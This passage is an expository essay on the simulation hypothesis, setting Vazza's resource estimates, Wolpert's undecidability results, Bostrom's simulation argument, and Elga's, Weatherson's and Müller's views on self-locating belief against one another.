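He applies these formulas to three cases. Two have a resolution down to the Planck length, which many physicists regard as the smallest meaningful distance. The third is a coarser simulation of Earth, with just enough detail to match observations of high-energy neutrinos that pass through the planet.

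| Vazza's case | Finest detail (cm) | Information (bits) | Energy (erg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible universe, full detail | 1.6 × 10⁻³³ | 3.5 × 10¹²⁴ | 8.9 × 10¹⁰⁸ |
| Earth, full detail | 1.6 × 10⁻³³ | 9.8 × 10⁷⁴ | 2.55 × 10⁵⁹ |
| Earth, low resolution | 1.2 × 10⁻²¹ | 1.65 × 10⁵¹ | 4.3 × 10³⁵ |

The visible universe contains about 2.7 × 10⁷⁸ erg, so the first simulation would need some 10³⁰ times more energy than there is. The second would need roughly the energy released by converting a whole globular cluster of stars, and about as much again for every time step. (Vazza's summary table gives 3.0 × 10⁵⁹ erg for this case, but his formula gives the lower figure.)

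The third case needs only as much energy to set up as the Sun radiates in two minutes, but it would run far too slowly. To follow the neutrinos, the simulation must advance in steps of about 4 × 10⁻³² seconds. Even on a black hole used as a computer, which Vazza treats as the fastest possible, simulating one second on Earth would take between about 1.3 million and 100 million years. Vazza gives the lower figure as 14 million years, but his 4.2 × 10¹³ seconds equal about 1.3 million years.

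These estimates depend on debatable choices. Vazza assumes that a simulator must store as much information as the Bekenstein bound, which is the most that a region could hold. The Earth has roughly 10⁵⁰ atoms, so his full-detail figure allows almost 10²⁵ bits for each atom. His energy estimate is for erasing bits, and a reversible computer can avoid much of that energy use. Vazza acknowledges this in a footnote and answers that error correction requires erasure, though that need not mean erasing every bit at every step. These doubts hardly matter for the whole visible universe because, if it has finitely many states, no part of it can store every state of the whole, by the counting argument.

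Edge and Brown (2026) published a commentary on Vazza's article in the same journal, *Frontiers in Physics*. In Simulism's *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, they object that Vazza estimated the resources needed to simulate physics, whereas Bostrom proposed only a simulation of experience. Bostrom's 2003 paper called it "obviously infeasible" to simulate the whole universe down to the quantum level without radically new physics. He required only enough detail to keep the simulated people from noticing anything wrong, so the simulators could leave out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior.

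In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) likewise says critiques such as Vazza's "miss the point". Simulators could fill in details only when someone looks, and if they made a mistake, they could edit the observers' memories or restart from a saved point.

Bostrom estimated in 2003 that simulating all the mental activity in human history would take 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations. Simulating a single second of Vazza's low-resolution Earth would take far more, about 4 × 10⁸² operations, even at one operation per bit per step.

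Vazza did consider simulating only people's brains. He argued that people share one world, so the simulators need a consistent model of it, and that this model "quickly escalates" into a detailed Earth once people do experiments. Edge and Brown reply that he asserts this escalation without demonstrating it. They have the better case on the neutrinos, because a detector at the South Pole records occasional flashes of light, and simulators could generate a plausible record of them without tracking every region of rock the neutrinos crossed.

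Vazza's point about consistency applies more strongly to computers. When people build a machine whose output they can check, the simulators have to do the computing needed to get that output right. Bostrom's 2003 paper makes an exception for such devices. If the people in a simulation run a simulation of their own, the computer at the base of the chain has to do the computing for both. Bostrom suggests that simulators would intervene before this took too much computation. Unless the base universe allows infinite computation, he says, most civilisations may be "leaf nodes" that never run genuine simulations. He accepts something close to Carroll's bottom level.

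When Edge and Brown's commentary appeared, Vazza (2026) joked on Mastodon about an endless loop of "you miss the point" and said he stood by his article. His claim covers only simulators who share our physics. He also generated a million imaginary universes with random values for six physical constants, and found some in which someone could run the low-resolution Earth in real time on a modest power supply. His results are therefore evidence against long chains of detailed simulations that all obey our laws, but not against a simulator whose laws are different.

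### What no single procedure can decide

Wolpert uses Rice's theorem to argue that there is no general test for whether one given universe can simulate another. The theorem applies to any property of the function a program computes, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. It states that no single procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether the program has that property.

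The recursion theorem gives a quick proof. Suppose such a procedure, D, existed, and let A be a program that has the property and B one that lacks it. By the theorem, there is a program that runs D on its own code, then behaves like B if D returns "yes" and like A if D returns "no". D's result for this program is wrong in either case.

Wolpert represents each universe by a program for its evolution function and derives a long list of undecidable questions. No procedure can determine, for every universe:

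- whether a given universe V can simulate it;
- whether it can simulate a given universe V′;
- whether it obeys the RPCT;
- whether it can simulate itself;
- whether it can simulate some other universe that can simulate it back.

The first of these is less interesting than it looks. If V obeys the RPCT, it can simulate every universe that obeys the PCT, so the answer for any such universe is "yes". The undecidability comes only from the familiar difficulty of telling whether a program halts on every input, which it must do to describe a universe at all. Wolpert words the result as if it also covered programs already known to halt, but Rice's theorem does not establish that.

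The second question is hard even for programs that always halt. Take any Turing machine M and imagine a universe with a working computer whose memory is permanently erased at the moment when M, started on a blank tape, would halt. This universe satisfies the PCT, because its state at time t can be found by running M for t steps. If M never halts, the computer works forever and can simulate other universes. If M does halt, no answer stays in memory, and Definition 1 fails for any V′ with more than one possible outcome. A procedure for deciding which universes can simulate V′ would therefore solve the halting problem.

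Wolpert concludes from his list that our universe might be simulating itself accurately only up to some future time, when the simulated and simulating versions of us would diverge. He says we can never be sure this isn't so. Rice's theorem doesn't show that, because it rules out a single procedure that gives the right answer for every universe, but not a proof about a particular universe. Similarly, no procedure can decide for every program whether it halts, but a program consisting of the single command "stop" clearly does. The Turing machine beside an inert environment, for example, provably obeys both the PCT and the RPCT. If we can't settle the question for our own universe, that may be because we don't know enough about its laws and initial state.

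## What the results mean for Bostrom's simulation argument

A proof that some computer could simulate our universe would not tell us whether one does. Bostrom's 2003 argument tries to close that gap by counting people. He assumes that a computer running the right program would be conscious, and that a technologically mature civilisation, which he calls "posthuman", could afford to run a great many "ancestor simulations" of people like its own forebears. He argues that at least one of these propositions must then be true:

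1. Almost no civilisations at our level survive to become posthuman.
2. Almost no posthuman civilisations run many ancestor simulations.
3. We almost certainly live in a simulation.

Let p be the fraction of civilisations that become posthuman, N the average number of ancestor simulations that each of those runs, and H the average number of people who live in a civilisation before that stage. For every H people outside simulations there are pNH people inside them, so the fraction of people who live in simulations is

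f = pNH / (pNH + H) = pN / (pN + 1).

Suppose p = 0.01 and N = 1,000. One in every hundred civilisations then becomes posthuman and runs a thousand simulations. That makes 1,000 simulated histories for every 100 real ones, so f = 10/11, or about 91%. With a million simulations, f would be 99.99%. Bostrom expects posthuman computers to be so powerful that f will be close to one unless almost no civilisations become posthuman or almost none of those that do are interested in running simulations.

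Bostrom uses a principle of indifference to get from this fraction to a belief about ourselves. If we knew that a fraction x of all people with experiences like ours were simulated, and had no information about which group we were in, our credence (degree of belief) that we were simulated should be x. He compares this to a harmless stretch of DNA that a fraction x of people carry and only a test can detect. Given how little we know, he thought it sensible to divide our credence roughly evenly among the three propositions, and he did not conclude that we live in a simulation.

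*A patch for the simulation argument* (Bostrom and Kulczycki, 2011) tries to repair a flaw in the formula. H cancels only if civilisations that become posthuman have about as many people beforehand as those that never do. If each of the 99 failed civilisations in the example above had a hundred times as many people as the successful one, the simulated share would fall from 91% to about 9%. One of the paper's two patches assumes that the length of the period before the posthuman stage does not vary by a vast factor. The other uses our position in history as evidence that most people with experiences like ours are in simulations.

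The computer at the base of a stack of simulations has to supply the computing power for all of them, so Bostrom thought that simulating even one posthuman civilisation might require too much. If so, he wrote, we should expect our simulation to end when we are about to become posthuman.

Wolpert's theorems don't give values for p or N, because they address which simulations are mathematically possible, while Bostrom asks how many people are in them. Bostrom doesn't need the simulation lemma, because his simulations only have to convince the people in them. Wolpert also lets the simulators live under any laws of physics. This makes his results more general, but it removes Bostrom's basis for estimating N, which is what a computer could do under our own physics. Nobody can make such an estimate for beings whose physics is unknown.

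### Wolpert's objections to assigning a probability

Wolpert thinks that attempts to put a probability on the simulation hypothesis are badly posed. He says many papers assume that all universes are equally likely. But universes with a finite W and a computable evolution function form a countably infinite set, meaning they could be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without end. No uniform distribution exists over such a set, because probabilities must add up to one. They would add up to infinity if every universe had the same positive probability, and to zero if every universe had probability zero.

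This is correct, but it rules out only equal probabilities. One could give the first universe on the list a probability of 1/2, the next 1/4, the next 1/8 and so on, which adds up to one. Wolpert's appendix on Turing machines describes a less arbitrary method, generating programs by tossing a coin. In a programming language where no complete program is the beginning of another, a program of L bits has probability 2⁻ᴸ, so universes with shorter programs get more weight. The difficulty is choosing the language. Switching from one universal language to another changes each weight by at most a fixed factor, but that factor can be enormous, and computer science gives no way to decide which language is right.

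Bostrom's indifference principle applies to people rather than universes. If one universe contains ten billion people in simulations and one billion outside, a uniform distribution over those eleven billion people is well defined. Wolpert's objection does apply, however, if the universe contains infinitely many simulated people and infinitely many unsimulated ones. Counting one simulated person for each unsimulated one makes the simulated fraction 1/2, while counting nine for each makes it 9/10, and both methods eventually count everybody. Bostrom would then need a reason to prefer one way of counting, such as counting people in ever larger regions of space.

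Wolpert also argues that the simulation graph can't supply the weights, because two different universes can each simulate the other, so the arrows don't put universes in order. Elsewhere in the paper he claims to prove something stronger, that nobody can assign a coin-toss measure to a natural set of universes. The weights based on program length are a counterexample to the stronger claim, since they ignore the arrows. The weaker claim is right and has a simpler proof. If all the universes obey the PCT and the RPCT, each has an arrow to every other, and swapping any two universes leaves the graph unchanged. Weights that depended only on the graph would therefore have to be equal, which is impossible.

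Wolpert also questions what the probability that we are simulated means, since no experiment could check it and he finds it hard to see what a degree of belief amounts to when no decision depends on it. But decisions could depend on it, and Robin Hanson's *How to live in a simulation*, which Wolpert cites, is about how people should behave if they might be in one.

### Which of the duplicates am I?

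In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004), the philosopher Adam Elga invents a case in which a great deal depends on such a belief. Dr. Evil is on the moon, about to destroy the Earth, when the Philosophy Defense Force writes to him. It has made an exact duplicate of him, who is reading the same message in a replica of his base, and it will torture the duplicate unless the duplicate surrenders. Elga argues that Dr. Evil should think it as likely as not that he is the duplicate, and so should surrender.

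Elga's principle is that two predicaments deserve equal credence if they feel exactly alike and occur in the same possible world. He deliberately limits it to one world, so it does not require anyone to take seriously the idea that nothing exists except their own brain in a vat, which would be a different world.

Elga argues for the principle by imagining a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads. Experimenters toss it while a man called Al is asleep, and duplicate him whatever the result. The next morning, both men wake in the same state of mind. Elga then changes the experiment so that only one of them wakes, Al if the coin landed heads and the duplicate if it landed tails. Elga says that whoever wakes should still give heads a credence of 10%, because the man knew beforehand that somebody would wake up feeling just like this.

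That answer forces equal credence. Let q be Al's credence, in the original experiment, that he is Al. If he then learned that he was either Al after heads or the duplicate after tails, his credence in heads would become

0.1q / (0.1q + 0.9(1 − q)),

which equals 0.1 only if q = 1/2. But someone who trusts his memories can run the argument backwards. If he sets q at 0.9, he should wake up in the changed experiment with a credence of 0.5 in heads. He will see nothing wrong with this, since he thinks he is probably Al, and Al wakes only after heads. For Elga, the evidence is merely that someone woke up with these memories. The coin doesn't settle which of them is right about the evidence.

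Elga admits to some discomfort too. Dr. Evil could protect himself by installing hundreds of brains in vats that feel just as he does and that will be tortured if they surrender. The Defense Force could respond with thousands, and he with millions, until the fate of the Earth depended on a "brain race".

Wolpert thinks that self-simulation makes counting even harder, and that this is "perhaps fatal" to the idea of assigning a probability. If we simulate ourselves, we are both simulator and simulated, and it is unclear how many instances of us to count.

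In a specific case, one can count how many times an experience has occurred. In the earlier example with a tenfold slowdown, the computer halts at step 10,000, when the nested universes have reached steps 1,000, 100, 10 and 1. If simulated people have experiences, someone's experience at step 500 has occurred twice by then, once in the outer universe and once in the first simulation. An experience at step 50 has occurred three times, and one at step 5 four times. Under Elga's principle, a person who knew all this should have a credence of 1/2 in being simulated at step 500, 2/3 at step 50 and 3/4 at step 5. The credence is well defined at each step, although it is odd that it changes during a person's life.

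A computer that meets Definition 1 need not produce all these instances, because it may reach the right final state by a shortcut, without simulating anyone's life step by step. The fact that self-simulation is possible does not by itself change Bostrom's fraction, which depends on how many simulations people actually run.

### Weatherson's reply to Bostrom

Elga's principle fits self-simulation better than it fits Bostrom's argument. It covers only people whose experiences are exactly alike, whereas ancestor simulations would contain billions of different people. Bostrom maintained that indifference still applies if we have no information about which minds are simulated. In *Are You a Sim?*, Weatherson (2003) tried four ways of making this precise and found that none supports Bostrom's argument.

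Without restrictions, the principle is plainly false, because someone who knows that few people like spaghetti westerns can still be sure that she likes them. Weatherson derives a contradiction from the version restricted to properties that a person doesn't know she has. He imagines Rat, a perfectly rational woman who knows that over 90% of people are Sims, his name for conscious simulated people. One night she stubs her toe while drinking vodka, watching baseball and thinking about Bostrom's argument in a rocking chair. Almost nobody else has had that experience. Weatherson calls someone a "suman" if they are either a human who has had it or a Sim who has not.

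Nearly all Sims are sumans, so more than 85% of people are sumans. If Rat matches her credences to both percentages, she must be at least 75% confident that she is both a Sim and a suman, and therefore that she has never had the experience. But she knows she has had it. A rule could exclude properties like "suman", but Weatherson argues that any purely formal rule of this kind would also exclude "Sim".

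Weatherson's most sympathetic reading applies indifference only to Rat's credences before she has any evidence. Bostrom's conclusion then follows if all her later evidence is independent of whether she is a Sim, but Weatherson sees no reason to grant this. On some theories of evidence, seeing a dagger and seeing a simulated dagger provide different evidence even if they feel the same. He also warns that having no reason to think the evidence favours one side is not a reason to think it favours neither. Rat may therefore stay confident that she is human, though Weatherson does not say she must.

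The suman example works well against a formal rule, but less well against what Bostrom actually said. Rat's evening bears on whether she is a suman, and Bostrom's principle applies only to people who lack such information. It is still disputed whether ordinary experience tells us anything about whether we are simulated. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz thinks it does, and argues in his blog post *Are we living in a computer simulation?* that simulation scenarios are less probable to begin with and that his evidence is less likely in them. Anyone who finds that plausible can accept Bostrom's formula and still resist the last step of the simulation argument.

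Weatherson later objected to Elga's principle too, arguing in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?* (2005) that it confuses uncertainty, where we do not know the odds, with risk, where we do. Dr. Evil knows that there are two of him, but nobody has drawn one of them at random.

### Is each copy "really us"?

Elga assumes that Dr. Evil is one of the two men, even though he can't tell which. Wolpert argues instead that if we simulate ourselves, all the instances are us. He calls it "meaningless" to ask which is real and which is a copy, because no experiment could tell them apart from the inside. The simulated person keeps doing whatever the original did, after a delay, whereas a clone would start to behave differently.

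Wolpert's reasoning resembles Leibniz's identity of indiscernibles, the principle that things that share all their properties are the same thing. *The Future of Scientific Simulations* (2008) uses this principle against the simulation hypothesis. Unless we find a "bug", or some property that only a simulation could have, the supposed simulated universe is just reality, and the hypothesis seems useless.

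But two things can be indistinguishable from the inside and still be distinct. The philosopher Max Black imagined a universe containing only two exactly similar iron spheres, and most people would say that there are two of them. The case for counting two is stronger in self-simulation, because the outer and inner person have different causal roles. The outer person's computer produces the inner person, so if an outside force destroyed that computer, only the inner person would vanish. The inner life also happens later. Wolpert accepts these facts, describing one version of us as "directly controlling" the other and mentioning the delay, but he still says that the two are "one and the same".

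Wolpert needs to distinguish being the same by description from being the same object, since two copies of a novel are the same book but separate objects. His argument shows that the instances share a description and that no inhabitant could find out which one they are. It doesn't show that there is no fact about which one they are. For example, Dr. Evil can't find out whether he is the original or the duplicate, but only the duplicate is in danger of torture.

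Wolpert's worry about how many instances to count arises only if one switches between treating them as distinct people and treating them as one person. If they are distinct people, one can count them and apply Elga's principle. If they are all one person, there is only one to count, and it makes no sense to ask whether that person is the simulated one.

Wolpert adds a case in which the simulators can't understand their own simulation. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on scrambled data without unscrambling it, and anyone with the key can decode the result. If the operators ran our universe this way and lost the key, they would need a huge amount of computing to read it, while we would notice nothing. He suggests that our laws of physics might then "be pure noise", though they would only look like noise to someone without the key. The scrambled output also doesn't satisfy Definition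 1 as it stands, because it is not in the fixed code the definition requires.

### Müller's alternative to counting

The physicist Markus Müller gives up counting copies in the theory he set out in *Algorithmic idealism* (2024), which *Foundations of Physics* published in 2026. The updated online version (2026) opens with a dying patient who has paid a company to scan him after death and run the result on a computer, and who asks whether he will wake up in the simulation. His doctor calls this a non-question because there is nothing to know beyond the fact that there is a human being now and there will be a running computer later.

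Müller thinks the question has an answer. He describes a person at a given moment by a "self state", which in his simplest model is a string of bits, and postulates that the present self state alone fixes the chances of the next one. These chances come from a mathematical form of induction that favours continuations a short program could generate. He proposes this as a law of nature about what will happen to someone, not merely as advice on what to believe. Under this law, the number of brains or computers that contain the same self state does not affect the chances.

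Müller therefore rejects Bostrom's step from "most people are simulated" to "you are probably simulated". In his theory, "I am in a simulation" has no literal meaning, because a self state does not belong to any one of the places where it occurs. One can still ask what will happen next, such as whether the Moon will give way to the laughing face of our programmer or life will go on as usual. Induction favours life as usual, however many simulations there are in which the programmer appears.

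This doesn't imply that we live outside a simulation. If a simulation runs without interference, Müller sees no difference between living in it and living in a free-standing world with the same laws. He concludes that switching it off would not end its inhabitants' lives, because their chances depend only on their self states. *Algorithmic idealism* goes further than Wolpert's claim about copies, which does not say that a person survives the loss of the computer. *Algorithmic Idealism I* (2024), a separate paper on the theory, stresses that this prediction of survival depends on the theory and does not follow from computer science or physics alone.

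Müller's theory relies on an assumption like Wolpert's PCT. If the relevant physical processes are computable, theorems about induction guarantee that his predictions will agree with ordinary physics in the long run. He offers this agreement as a reason to trust the theory in cases nobody else can check, such as the dying patient's. But the agreement can't count against Bostrom, whose principle of indifference is just as compatible with ordinary physics. Müller's argument that his postulate explains why we seem to live in a world with simple laws would be better support. So far he has proved this only in his simplest model, in which a self state can never forget anything, and he is still looking for a more realistic one.

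### Responses to Wolpert's paper

Elga and Weatherson wrote some twenty years before Wolpert, and few scholarly replies to his paper appear to have been published so far. The best-known response is Hossenfelder's March 2026 video. According to Simulism, she had earlier called the simulation hypothesis "pseudoscience". Summify's automatic summary of the video, *The Simulation Hypothesis Gets Scientific Backing*, indicates that she now sees Wolpert's framework as a promising start, though less developed as physics than as computer science. The summary misspells his name throughout, so it is a poor guide to her exact views.

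It also attributes to the video the idea that physicists might look for a theory of everything by studying the programmer's universe. Wolpert's results offer little help with that, because the simulation lemma doesn't require the two universes to have similar laws. Even if we knew that someone was simulating us, and knew our own laws completely, we could infer almost nothing about the laws of the programmer's universe except that they allow our universe to be simulated.
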